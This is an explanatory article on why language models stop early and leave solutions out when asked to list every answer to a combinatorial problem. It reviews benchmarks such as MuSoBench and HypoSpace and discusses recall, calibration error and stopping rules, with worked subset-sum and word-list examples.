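# Premature stopping of search in language models: why a model may return some but not all solutions to a combinatorial problem

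## Finding one solution and finding all of them

Large language models sometimes return an incomplete list when a user asks for every solution to a problem. The solutions they do list may all be correct, and a model may report high confidence if asked how sure it is. This behaviour is easiest to study in combinatorial problems, where a solution is a selection or arrangement of items from a fixed collection. If the problem is small, an ordinary program can find the full solution set, meaning every answer that satisfies the constraints, and anyone can then compare the model's list with it.

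*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such tasks. One problem is to find every subset of {18, 25, 16, 45, 48, 40, 38, 14, 22, 8} that sums to 62. There are five solutions: {8, 14, 18, 22}, {8, 14, 40}, {8, 16, 38}, {14, 48} and {22, 40}.

Suppose a model returns {14, 48}, {22, 40} and {8, 14, 40}, and states 95% confidence in its answer. Its precision, the share of returned answers that are correct, is 100%. Its recall, the share of true solutions that it returned, is 60%, because it returned three of the five and the other two are omissions. Its confidence exceeds its recall by 35 percentage points, and Guan and colleagues call this kind of gap "reasoning overconfidence". They measure performance by recall alone because a score that included precision would make omissions harder to see.

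### What a complete list has to establish

A reader can check that {14, 48} is a solution by adding the two numbers and ignoring the other eight. Checking that a list of solutions is complete means ruling out every subset that is not on it, and ten numbers have 1,023 non-empty subsets.

Short arguments can rule out many subsets at once. The five smallest numbers, 8, 14, 16, 18 and 22, sum to 78, so no subset with five or more members can sum to 62. This removes 638 candidates. The only odd numbers in the set are 25 and 45. A subset with an even sum must contain both or neither, and together they make 70, so neither can appear in a solution. That leaves 162 subsets of at most four members drawn from the other eight numbers. The solver must still check or rule out these 162 before claiming to have found every solution, no matter how many correct ones it has listed.

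The difference also affects anyone who reviews the list afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that a reviewer can see and challenge a wrong entry, but has to redo the work of writing the list to discover a missing one.

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, the "another solution" problem is to find a solution that is not among those already known, or report that none exists. Solving it repeatedly until none remain gives a complete list. *The Complexity of Maximal Common Subsequence Enumeration* (2025), a paper on listing certain sequences that several strings share, also shows that a fast method for listing all solutions can be used to check quickly whether a list is complete. Here, a fast method is one whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input and output. The check runs the method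 for as long as it would need if the known solutions were the only ones. If the method finishes, comparing its list with the known one shows whether any solutions are missing. If it is still running, there must be more solutions.

Finding some solutions to a problem can be much easier than completing the list. *The Complexity of Finding Additional Solutions* (2026) constructs a problem in which a first solution can be found in polynomial time, as can one more solution beyond any fixed number of given ones. But finding one more beyond a list of arbitrary length is FNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any search problem whose answers are quick to check. The problem was built for the proof, so the result does not show that timetables or number puzzles have this property. This kind of theory also does not explain a model's failure on ten numbers, which a laptop can search exhaustively in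 a fraction of a second.

### The same search with two stopping rules

Depth-first search is a standard procedure for problems like this one. It extends one partial solution as far as it can, then backs up and tries the next option. Here it can take the eight usable numbers in descending order (48, 40, 38, 22, 18, 16, 14, 8) and try including each number before trying to leave it out. It can abandon any branch whose total exceeds 62 or can no longer reach 62.

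With 48 in the subset, the remaining numbers must sum to 14. The numbers from 40 down to 16 are too large, but 14 fits, which gives the first solution, {14, 48}. A program written to find only one solution stops here.

A program that must find every solution records {14, 48} and backs up. Without 14, only 8 is small enough to add to 48, and no remaining number fills the gap of 6. The program then drops 48 and starts from 40, which leaves 22. Either 22 itself or 14 and 8 can supply that, giving two more solutions. Starting from 38 leaves 24, which 16 and 8 supply. Starting from 22 leaves 40, which 18, 14 and 8 supply. The program now has all five solutions, but it still has branches to check. With 22 but not 18, the remaining 16, 14 and 8 sum to 38, two short of the 40 required. Without 22, the four remaining numbers sum to 56, six short of the target. No untried branches remain, so the program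 halts.

Both programs take the same steps until they find the first solution, but their stopping rules differ. "Find one" stops there, while "find all" continues until no untried branch is left, however many solutions it has found. The last two branches produced no solutions, but searching them was necessary to establish that the five subsets were the complete set. Programmers sometimes set other rules, such as stopping after three solutions or after a minute of computing. With a limit of three, this search would return the same three subsets as the hypothetical model.

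### How a language model ends a list

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, explains that the vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token. The response ends when the software picks that token. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) prove that this process is equivalent to choosing at each step whether to stop and, if not, which token to write next.

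Chen and colleagues write out the same idea for whole entries on a list. If the task is *t* and the entries are *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, the probability that the model produces exactly that list is

$$p(\text{stop} \mid t, e_1,\dots,e_k)\;\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(e_i \mid t, e_1,\dots,e_{i-1}).$$

The product covers what the model writes next, and the factor in front of it covers when the model stops. Neither contains a term for the solutions not yet written. The stopping factor alone can make many lists too short. For example, if a model never makes an error in an entry but has a 20% chance of ending the list after each one, its chance of reaching a fifth entry is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. More than half of its lists would have fewer than five entries, even though every entry would be correct.

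A language model's probability of stopping depends on everything written so far, so if the text shows an orderly search that has finished its last branch, the model can take that into account. But a depth-first program keeps an exact record of untried branches and stops when none remain. A language model has such a record only if it writes one out or somehow computes one internally from the text. Otherwise, it may stop just because the list looks finished.

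A well-formed ending does not show that a response is complete. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a method for shortening model output that uses sentence endings and balanced brackets to find places where a response can safely stop. It acknowledges that a response can end at such a place and still omit information that the user requested. Developers have little direct means of making responses longer. OpenAI's help page on response length describes a setting for the maximum number of tokens but none for the minimum, so anyone who wants a longer answer has to ask for it in the prompt.

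Much therefore depends on what the model writes before the list. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Ordinary chat models write a short one, perhaps a few lines, when prompted to think step by step. Reasoning models, which developers train to check their work and backtrack before answering, write long ones that can run to thousands of tokens. The distinction now depends partly on settings, since developers can set the reasoning effort of some of OpenAI's GPT-5 models to "none". A long chain gives the model room to carry out something like the search above. It also adds a second place to stop, because a reasoning model must end its reasoning with a special marker (the end-of-thinking token) before it writes the list, and it must then end the list as well.

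### Confidence, calibration and what the number refers to

Verbalised confidence is a number that the model generates as text when asked how confident it is. Guan and colleagues let the model finish its answer and then ask it to rate its confidence "in the proposed answer" from 0 to 100. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formalises this as a sequence in which the model writes a reasoning trace, then an answer, then a number conditioned on both.

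For a question with one answer, the stated confidence is the probability that the answer is correct. It is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For a list, the stated confidence is ambiguous. In the example, 95% could mean that the listed subsets are very probably correct, which they are, or that the list is very probably complete, which it isn't. It could also be an estimate of the share of solutions found, and only under this reading are the 95% and the recall of 60% the same kind of quantity. The phrase "the proposed answer" doesn't specify which meaning the model should use, so some of any measured gap between confidence and recall could come from the wording of the question.

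The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The method sorts problems into groups by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and average performance in each group, and averages those differences with larger groups counting for more. With recall as the measure of performance,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{recall}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|,$$

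where *n*ₘ is the number of problems in group *m* and *N* is the total.

For example, a model might state 95% confidence on six of ten problems and average 60% recall on them, a gap of 35 points. On the other four, it might state 70% confidence and average 80% recall, a gap of 10 points. The ECE would then be 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 10 = 25 points.

The model was overconfident on the six problems and underconfident on the four, but taking absolute values hides the direction of the errors. A model that understated its recall by 25 points on every problem would get the same score. Averaging the signed errors over the ten problems gives 17 points of overconfidence. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) introduced a signed measure, the Net Calibration Error, for this reason. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part. They also warn that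 the grouped estimate depends on the number of groups and tends to be too high.

A low ECE can also be misleading. Average recall over the ten problems is 68%. If the model had stated 68% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but a user could not have told from its confidence which lists to distrust. Wang and colleagues make this point about single answers, and it applies equally to lists.

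### Four routes to an incomplete list

A model with a recall of 60% could have missed the remaining solutions in at least four ways, which require different remedies. Recall alone does not show which of them occurred.

The model may search the subsets that contain 48 or 40, write down three solutions, and stop without searching the branches that start from 38 and 22. Its work up to that point is correct, and continuing the same search would find the other two solutions.

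The model may search to the end but skip a branch or wrongly rule one out. It might conclude that nothing completes 38, overlooking 16 and 8, then go on to find {8, 14, 18, 22} and return four subsets. An instruction to continue would not obviously help, because the model has already reached the end of its search. It would have to recheck a branch it had closed.

A model may return only some of the solutions because it runs out of output length. Guan and colleagues capped each output at 20,480 tokens, which is ample for five short subsets. In their other task, the model must produce course timetables, each printed as a table. If a table takes 100 tokens, the cap leaves room for about 200 of them, and fewer if a long chain of thought has used some of the tokens. A model that reaches the cap might have continued correctly without it.

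A model may also abbreviate its answer. It gives three subsets followed by "and so on", or reports that there are five and prints a sample. Such a model may have completed the search. Guan and colleagues tried to prevent abbreviation by demanding all solutions "without using ellipsis" in their prompt and telling the model that the content of each solution matters more than the count.

Of these kinds of incomplete list, only one cut off by the length limit can be reliably identified from information outside the text. Claude's API attaches a stop reason to every response, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* documents one code for a response that reached its token limit and another for a response that ended naturally. A list that halts early, skips a branch or trails off in "and so on" would normally return the code for a natural ending, as would a complete list.

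## Tests on problems whose full solution set is known

The ten-number puzzle comes from MuSoBench, a benchmark that Guan and colleagues built to compare the share of solutions a model returns with the confidence it reports. They argue that earlier tests with several right answers either restricted the solutions tightly or, as with story writing, left them practically unlimited, and that neither kind gives a reliable estimate of completeness. MuSoBench uses problems for which a program can find every solution, sorted by how many solutions they have.

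### Subset sums and timetables

SubsetSum, one of the benchmark's two tasks, consists of puzzles like the ten-number one. A program generates each puzzle by drawing a set of distinct integers, picking a random non-empty subset and using its sum as the target, so every puzzle has at least one solution.

The other task, TimeTabling, lists courses, each with a teacher and permitted time slots and rooms. A valid schedule gives every course a slot and a room without assigning a teacher or room to two courses at the same time. In one sample problem, Course 0 can run in slot 3 or 4, Course 1 in slot 0 or 4, and Course 2 in slot 3 or 4. Each course has its own room, but Courses 0 and 1 share a teacher. Those two courses have four combinations of slots, one of which is invalid because it puts both in slot 4. Each of the other three works with either slot for Course 2, so there are six valid schedules.

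Suppose the problem had a fourth course with its own teacher, its own room and two possible slots. There would then be 12 schedules, and a fifth course of the same kind would make 24. Each new course doubles the list but makes the reasoning barely more difficult, because it doesn't affect the other courses.

For both tasks, an exhaustive backtracking program found every solution, and the researchers then checked the results by hand. They sorted the problems into levels by number of solutions (for example, 1–50 and 51–100) and kept generating problems until each level held 100. TimeTabling has ten levels and SubsetSum has seven, for a total of 1,700 problems.

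The prompts call, in capitals, for all feasible solutions and give a format that ends with a line for the total number of solutions "shown above". That line counts only the solutions the model has written, so the model can fill it in correctly wherever it stops. One sample answer in the SubsetSum prompt, {1, 4, 4}, is impossible in a set of distinct integers, although the prompt includes a note that the samples only illustrate the format.

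Guan and colleagues compared short chains of thought with long ones in three pairs of models: Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and on, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini. They also told the short-chain models to think step by step. All the models worked in text, without running code. The researchers used verbalised confidence partly because it works on models whose internals are inaccessible, and they cite earlier evidence that it tracks a model's internal probabilities.

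### What counts as reasoning overconfidence

For a problem *x* with true solution set *Ŷ*, a model that returns the set *Y* is reasoning-overconfident, in the formal definition, if

$$\text{conf}(Y \mid x) > \frac{|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|\hat{Y}|}.$$

The right-hand side is recall. Confidence that exceeds recall by a single point is enough to satisfy this formula, though Guan and colleagues describe confidence in their introduction as something that "significantly exceeds" the model's ability to recover the full set.

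They also describe reasoning overconfidence as unwarranted certainty that the returned set is complete, which differs from what the formula measures. A model that finds 60% of the solutions and reports 60% confidence is not overconfident by the formula, but if that figure is the probability that no solutions are missing, it is much too high.

The paper also claims that the mismatch between confidence and performance often causes a model to stop searching early. MuSoBench's main measurements cannot establish this, because the model rates its confidence after finishing the list. It could have stopped for an unrelated reason and then given a high rating to whatever it had written.

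### Recall and calibration

On TimeTabling, every short-chain model had an ECE above 78.22%. A model that stated 95% confidence on every problem and found 17% of the schedules would have an ECE of about 78%. Long chains lowered the ECE by at least 18.28% in every pair. Among the reasoning models, o4-mini's ECE fell to single digits, while the ECEs of the two open models, Qwen3-8B with thinking on and DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 56.46%.

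Guan and colleagues show most of their recall results as plots. The exact figures they print are for Qwen3-8B with thinking on:

| Task | Precision | Recall | ECE | Average confidence (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeTabling | 54.88% | 9.99% | 77.23% | 87.22% |
| SubsetSum | 85.98% | 21.24% | 68.31% | 89.55% |

The last column follows from the other figures and does not appear in the paper. Average confidence can exceed average recall by at most the ECE, and the gap equals the ECE if the model was not underconfident in any confidence group.

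A reasoning model found about a tenth of the valid schedules and a fifth of the valid subsets, while its stated confidence was probably close to 90% on both tasks. The SubsetSum results are consistent with a model that lists mostly correct answers and omits the rest. The TimeTabling results fit that description less well because nearly half of the schedules in a typical answer broke a constraint. On that task, the model made mistakes in its search as well as leaving it unfinished.

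The same figures imply a minimum error rate with thinking off. If long chains of thought lowered the model's TimeTabling error by at least 18.28 percentage points, its error without them was at least 95.5%. The wording also allows 18.28% to be a relative reduction, in which case the error was at least 94.5%. On either reading, and assuming the figures come from the same runs, the model found at most about 5.5% of the schedules while its stated confidence was nearly total.

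Among answers with long reasoning chains, longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence, and Guan and colleagues conclude that extra computation makes a model more cautious. Problem difficulty could also explain this correlation, since harder problems take longer to work through and are more likely to lower the model's confidence. Their experiment that cuts chains off at scheduled points is a better test because it varies the amount of reasoning on the same problem.

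As problems became more complex, the short-chain models' stated confidence stayed high even though their recall dropped sharply, while the long-chain models' confidence fell. Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, barely affected recall or ECE. The researchers take this to mean that choosing tokens more randomly does not make a model search more widely.

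They also tried to show that the effect extends beyond combinatorial problems, using NoveltyBench, a benchmark for creative generation, but reported results only for Qwen. Long chains raised its score for distinct answers from 36.80% to 45.20% and lowered the corresponding calibration error from 65.73% to 56.13%. This is weaker evidence than the main results. Creative prompts have no complete solution set, so the score does not measure recall. A model could also reasonably be confident in a good answer that resembles its other answers.

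Scoring is also less clear outside closed problems. *Riddle Quest* (2026), a study of riddles with several valid answers, found that models often committed to one answer even when explicitly asked for all of them. They also sometimes merged answers, writing "a measuring device" where the reference list had a scale, a ruler and a timer. A grader could count that as one answer, three or none, an ambiguity that does not arise with subsets of integers.

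### Confidence in the entries or in the list

The Qwen3-8B figures show roughly how much the ambiguity of "the proposed answer" matters. On SubsetSum, the model's average confidence was at most 89.55% and its precision was 85.98%. If it took the question to be whether the subsets it listed were correct, its confidence was close to right on average. The 68-point gap is between its confidence and its recall.

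On TimeTabling, the ambiguity cannot explain all of the error. If confidence was at its upper limit of 87%, it exceeded precision by 32 points and recall by 77. The model was overconfident about the schedules it listed, and the other 45 points count as error only if the question was about completeness. If the model meant the probability that its list was complete, the error would be larger than the published one, because a list with 10% recall is incomplete.

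The paper's appendix also defines a version of ECE that compares confidence with precision, but the reported MuSoBench results use only the version based on recall. Reporting both would have helped to distinguish the two readings, as would asking the model separately whether its listed solutions are valid and what share of all solutions they make up.

The single-digit error for o4-mini shows that the wording does not produce a large gap in every model. If o4-mini's lists were correct but incomplete and its confidence was correspondingly low, that would be good evidence that it judged completeness. But if it found nearly all of the solutions, precision and recall would be nearly equal, and its confidence would look well calibrated whichever one it was estimating.

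### The output limit and the meaning of complexity

The two example levels allow a rough estimate of how much the 20,480-token limit could lower recall. Each level covers a range of 50 solution counts. If the other levels do too, problems in the tenth TimeTabling level have 451 to 500 schedules. At 100 tokens per schedule, printing them all would take at least 45,000 tokens, more than twice the limit.

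On those assumptions, a model that used its whole output for correct schedules could average about 77% recall over the ten levels. If it first used 15,000 tokens for reasoning, it could average no more than about 35%. If reasoning used up the entire limit, the response would contain no answer and score zero. Guan and colleagues do not report how many responses reached the limit, so it is unknown how much the limit contributed to the low recall on TimeTabling (9.99%).

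SubsetSum is less exposed to this problem. With seven levels of the same width, a puzzle has at most 350 solutions, and a line with one subset takes perhaps 20 tokens. The longest list would then need about 7,000 tokens and leave more than 13,000 for reasoning. The 21.24% recall on SubsetSum is therefore better evidence of a failure in the search itself, although a long enough chain of reasoning could still have left too few tokens for the answer.

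*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that models would still omit items even with unlimited output. Without a fixed order to work through, a model has no principled way to check whether its list is complete, so it misses some items and repeats others. The paper treats output length as a separate problem that makes the first one worse, since a model may cut a long list short even after implicitly recognising more cases.

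Guan and colleagues describe MuSoBench's complexity scale in opposite ways in two versions of their paper. In the preprint, they describe greater complexity as a "much smaller" solution space. In the version published at the AAAI conference, the same sentence has "a bigger solution space". The conference wording makes more sense, because both versions measure complexity by the size of the solution space, and one would expect recall to fall as lists get longer under an output limit.

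Even on that reading, the number of solutions is an odd measure of difficulty, as the timetable with extra courses shows. It also makes the recall figures harder to interpret. A model that always wrote 20 correct solutions would have 80% recall on a problem with 25 solutions and 4% on one with 475. Its recall would fall sharply as complexity rose, even though it found the same number of solutions each time. Plotting the number of correct solutions alongside recall would show whether this is happening.

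### Comparing chat models with reasoning models

Guan and colleagues defend their pairs as a comparison of two approaches as people actually use them. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chain length. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and o4-mini are different models with different training, as are DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, although the two DeepSeek models are closely related. Only the Qwen pair uses the same weights, and even there the short-chain prompt has an extra instruction.

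The most impressive result, o4-mini's single-digit ECE, comes from the pair of models with the least in common, so it may be due to long chains or to anything else OpenAI changed between the two models. In the Qwen pair, where thinking mode is nearly the only difference, ECE with thinking on was still 77.23% on TimeTabling. Long chains seem to help, but the MuSoBench results do not show that they enable a model to find nearly all the solutions or to judge accurately what it has missed.

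### Requesting one solution at a time

A model can leave solutions out even when it does not decide when the search ends. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also uses problems whose solutions a program can list in full. Depending on the problem, the model proposes cause-and-effect graphs that fit a set of experiments, stacks of blocks that match a view from above, or logical expressions that fit some genetic observations. The researchers request one hypothesis at a time, usually as many times as there are valid hypotheses, and count how many different valid ones the model produces. The share of valid hypotheses found, which they call the "recovery rate", is the same measure as recall.

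GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 recovered between 95% and 100% of the solutions in the hardest of the original graph and block problems, where the block problems had 27 solutions each. The researchers then tried larger sets. All three models kept perfect validity, but recovery fell:

| Model | 160 possible graphs | 125 possible block structures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
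| Grok-4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |

Since every proposal was valid, each missing solution corresponds to a request that the model spent on a repeat.

Chen, Lin and colleagues explain such repeats with a short calculation. Suppose there are *M* valid hypotheses and the model produces hypothesis *h* with probability *p*(*h*) on each of *N* independent draws. The expected recovery is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{h}\bigl(1-(1-p(h))^{N}\bigr).$$

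The term inside the sum is the probability that *h* appears at least once. If a few solutions have most of the probability, the rest may never appear. For example, if 10 of 160 graphs share 95% of the probability, 160 draws produce at most 18 different graphs on average, because only eight draws are expected to fall outside those 10.

The formula also gives a baseline for the results. Independent draws do best when all hypotheses are equally likely, and expected recovery with *N* = *M* is then about 63%. GPT-5 recovered 98.8% of the 27 block structures, far more than independent draws could average. The paper calls its samples independent, but it also describes giving the model its earlier proposals in each task, and the scores make sense only if the models could see and avoid them. On the larger sets, the same models scored between 58% and 79%, about as well as an unbiased sampler with no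 memory of its earlier proposals.

This is a different failure from ending a list early, and better stopping would not fix it. It may be less common in MuSoBench, where a model writes one list and would probably not repeat a subset. *HypoSpace*, like MuSoBench, found that temperature had little effect. On the hardest genetic problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery was 46.0% at a temperature of 0.2 and 50.3% at 1.0, a difference well within the spread between runs. Tripling the number of requests changed recovery by between −9.9 and +1.8 points across three models.

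In a smaller test, Chen, Lin and colleagues let models decide when to stop and examined their written reasons for stopping. The problem had 40 valid logical expressions. GPT-4o found nine and wrote that it had covered the possibilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok-4 found 22, and both indicated that these were enough. The researchers classified the reasons by keyword search and used only one problem, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happens. But GPT-4o's claim was about completeness itself, so it avoids the ambiguity in MuSoBench's confidence question.

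### Models from 2026

The models in MuSoBench all date from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models from the summer of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, at their highest reasoning settings. Its main benchmark has 922 questions about 195 situations described in Chinese. Some questions ask for every case that the rules permit, and others ask for a count or whether something must be true. Two AI agents translated each situation into formal rules, logic solvers computed the answers, and a human expert reviewed the translations.

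The researchers had another model sort the wrong answers into nine types. For six of the seven models, the most common type was omitting valid cases, which made up 41% to 50% of their errors. These six omitted valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they included invalid ones. The seventh, GPT-5.6 Sol, included invalid cases (27.1% of its errors) more often than it omitted valid ones (22.6%).

These are shares of the errors, and the best models made few errors. GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.4% of the questions wrong, so fewer than 2% of its answers were wrong because of omissions. The same calculation gives nearly 5% for Claude Opus 5 and about 12% for Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. The rates must be higher on questions that ask for a full list, because these percentages include questions with nothing to omit.

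The two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made fewer errors on questions with larger answers. Zhang and colleagues split the listing and counting questions by the size of the correct answer, treating more than six listed cases or a count above 12 as large. Their error rates on the large half were 0.7 and 0.5 times those on the small half, while GLM-5.3's was 2.3 times as high. The drop is surprising because the scoring rule fails an answer for one missing case, and a longer list has more cases to miss. But the questions in the two halves may differ in other ways, and a list of seven cases is short compared with most of those in MuSoBench, so the result doesn't show that these models could list hundreds of timetables.

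Longer reasoning was not consistently associated with correct answers on the benchmark. On the hardest third of the situations, Claude Opus 5 used a median of 73,400 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong, which would fit a model that sometimes stops too soon. But Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro had the opposite pattern, with 11,900 tokens for correct answers and 26,400 for wrong ones. Claude's figure for correct answers is more than three times MuSoBench's output limit, although each situation came with almost five questions on average.

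Zhang and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results show omissions but not overconfidence. They interpret the omissions as a sign that models rule out possibilities too early. But their error category covers any missing case, so it would include searches that a model abandoned halfway as well as those in which it wrongly ruled out a branch.

They also tested models that could run code, using 100 harder questions with search spaces too large to work through in text. No model exceeded 16% accuracy without code. Running code raised every model's accuracy, by 16.7 to 40.1 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 reached 55.7%. Most of the programs were plain Python, and they commonly generated candidates and filtered them with handwritten rules. Such a program checks every candidate it generates, but it gives a wrong answer if the model has misread a rule, which is a risk when the background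 is about 8,700 Chinese characters long. MuSoBench's puzzles state their rules in a few lines, so a model that could write and run a short search program would probably list most of the solutions that the 2025 models missed.

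## Judging candidates one by one against listing them all

A model that leaves {22, 40} off its list may be unable to recognize it as a solution, or may confirm that it is one when asked. MuSoBench cannot distinguish these cases because its models never judge the solutions they omitted. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues had the same models list all solutions and judge candidates one by one, then compared the results.

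### One rule, two tasks

Each prompt in their main experiment contains 15 English words and a rule, such as that a word contains a double letter. The following list is made up, but it has the same form:

coffee, garden, window, balloon, river, summer, planet, mirror, candle, thunder, yellow, basket, forest, island, pencil

In the listing task, the model has to write out every word with a double letter and nothing else. The full answer is coffee, balloon, summer, mirror and yellow. In the judging task, it answers 15 separate prompts, each asking whether one word contains a double letter. If the model lists only coffee, balloon and summer but answers yes for "mirror" and "yellow", it has omitted two words that it can recognise as having double letters.

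The model doesn't have to remember or construct any candidates, because they are all in the prompt. This makes the task much easier than a subset-sum puzzle, where the model must construct each subset itself. Chen and colleagues used 240 word lists and four rules (a double letter, eight or more letters, "th" anywhere in the word, or "s" at the end), and a program computed the correct answers. The models answered without written reasoning, and the software always picked the most probable token.

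The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A list with three of the five words and no errors has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. Adding "candle" by mistake would lower the F1 to 0.67. Both wrong and missing entries can therefore lower F1, while only missing entries lower the recall that Guan and colleagues used. In the judging task, a yes for a matching word counts as a correct entry and a yes for any other word as a wrong one.

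The researchers repeated the experiment with lists of integers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime". They also asked the models to write the word rules as short programs and ran these on the 15 words. The table shows the F1 scores for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, where 3B means three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Model | Words, listing | Words, judging | Integers, listing | Integers, judging | Words, program |
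|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.978 |
| 14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 | not tested |

Every model was better at judging candidates than at listing them. The clearest evidence comes from the integers, which the 7B and 72B models judged almost perfectly one at a time but listed with scores of only 0.70 and 0.79. The models' lower listing scores cannot be explained by their not knowing the rule or which numbers satisfy it.

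Larger models wrote better lists, but they still scored higher at judging than at listing. On words, the gap was 0.34 for the smallest model and 0.29 for the largest. Models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families also judged better than they listed, although the gap for Mistral 7B was only 0.04. When the listing prompt was reworded, the 14B model's listing score ranged from 0.46 to 0.57, well below its judging score of 0.76.

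The program scores show that the models understood the rules. They are weaker evidence about listing, because the prompt stated the rule and a computer did all the checking. The programs even scored higher than the models' own word-by-word judgements, so using programs made up for errors in judging as well as in listing.

### Words omitted but recognised

In a test with repeated lists, both models left out many matching words that they accepted when judging one word at a time. A single list from the 72B model contained 54% of the matching words on average, but the model accepted about 98% of them individually. For the 7B model, the figures were 38% and about 95%.

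Some of that acceptance was indiscriminate. The 72B model judged 88% of the words correctly, and since it rejected almost no matching words, nearly all its errors were wrong acceptances. In a typical list of 15 words with about five matches, it therefore accepted one or two words that broke the rule. By the same calculation, the 7B model accepted almost four, more than a third of the non-matching words. Its 95% is therefore weaker evidence of recognition than the larger model's 98%.

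Chen and colleagues also pooled the words from 16 lists that each model wrote for the same prompt. Recall rose from 38% to 71% for the 7B model and from 54% to 84% for the 72B model, so the models included many of the words missing from one list in another. But they still found fewer matches by writing 16 lists than by answering 15 yes-or-no questions.

### What to write next, and when to stop

The formula for list-writing given earlier helps to explain what makes the listing task different. For the incomplete list in the example, with *t* standing for the task, it is

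$$p(\text{coffee}\mid t)\;p(\text{balloon}\mid t,\text{coffee})\;p(\text{summer}\mid t,\text{coffee},\text{balloon})\;p(\text{stop}\mid t,\text{coffee},\text{balloon},\text{summer}).$$

The first three factors concern what to write next. At each step the model has to favour a matching word that it has not yet written. It may instead wrongly write "candle", or skip from "summer" to "yellow", leaving out "mirror" unless it returns to it later.

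The last factor is when the list ends. The software always picked the most probable token, so the list would end as soon as ending became more probable than any single way of continuing. If ending was even slightly more probable after "summer", the list would omit both "mirror" and "yellow" every time.

When a model judges a single candidate, the prompt gives the word, and the model only has to assign more probability to the correct answer, yes or no. It doesn't have to decide which word to check next or whether it has checked enough words.

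Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, looked for signs of the stopping decision in the models' label probabilities. They had Llama 3 models list labels for short texts, such as all the emotions in a tweet, and recorded the probability of each possible label at every step. The larger and further-trained models usually gave almost all of the probability to one label, even when they went on to write others. This pattern looked much the same whether or not more labels followed.

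Models generally did not assign lower probabilities to the remaining labels just before stopping. However, Ma and colleagues compared the labels only with one another and left out the probability of ending the list, so their results do not show that stopping was unpredictable. They also found that the share of texts to which a model gave several labels rose and fell roughly with the share of prompt examples that had several labels. The length of a list can evidently depend on the example lists in the prompt as well as on how many labels fit the text.

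### How much of the gap comes from stopping

Unlike judging words one by one, listing requires the model to handle 15 words in one reply, copy the right ones and follow a format, as well as decide when to stop. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these demands with an intermediate task, in which the model writes yes or no for each of the 15 words in a single reply. The model can't skip a word or stop early without breaking the instructions. They collected the words marked yes and scored them as a list.

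| Model | Free list | All 15 words labelled in one reply | One word per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.405 | 0.471 | 0.646 |
| 14B | 0.475 | 0.590 | 0.734 |
| 72B | 0.483 | 0.714 | 0.718 |

For the 7B model, labelling every word in one reply helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from asking about one word at a time. Its main difficulty was judging many words in one reply. The 72B model labelled all 15 words in one reply almost as well as it judged them separately. For this model, labelling every word closed 0.231 of the 0.235 gap between writing only the matching words and judging each word separately.

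The 72B result fits an explanation in terms of skipping or stopping, because the labels force the model to visit every word and leave a written record of each decision. But a free list also gives the model more chances to write a wrong word, and the F1 score does not distinguish the two kinds of error. Both seem to have occurred. If the lists had contained no wrong words, F1 could not have been lower than recall, yet the 72B model's F1 was 0.48 and its recall was 54%. (The comparison is rough, since the recall figure comes from lists written with some randomness and the F1 from lists without it.)

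Errors in the smaller models' lists look even less like early stopping. The matching sets averaged 4.89 words, but the 7B model wrote 5.49 words per list with its usual prompt format. Its F1 in that run was 0.417, so a list of average length would have had about two correct words and three wrong ones, with nearly three matches missing. A version of the model without instruction tuning wrote 8.50 words per list and scored slightly lower. This counts against the idea that instruction tuning had taught the model to give short answers, at least in this case.

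The 3B model often failed to copy words from the prompt. In a separate test of output formats, 42% of the words it wrote were not among the 15 in the prompt, compared with 5% for the 7B model and 1% for the 14B model.

That test also replaced the free list with a form in which the model marked every word true or false. The form fixes the length of the reply, so the model no longer decides when to stop. F1 rose by between 0.02 and 0.13 across the three models but stayed 0.23 to 0.30 below the scores for separate judgements, a gap that early stopping cannot explain.

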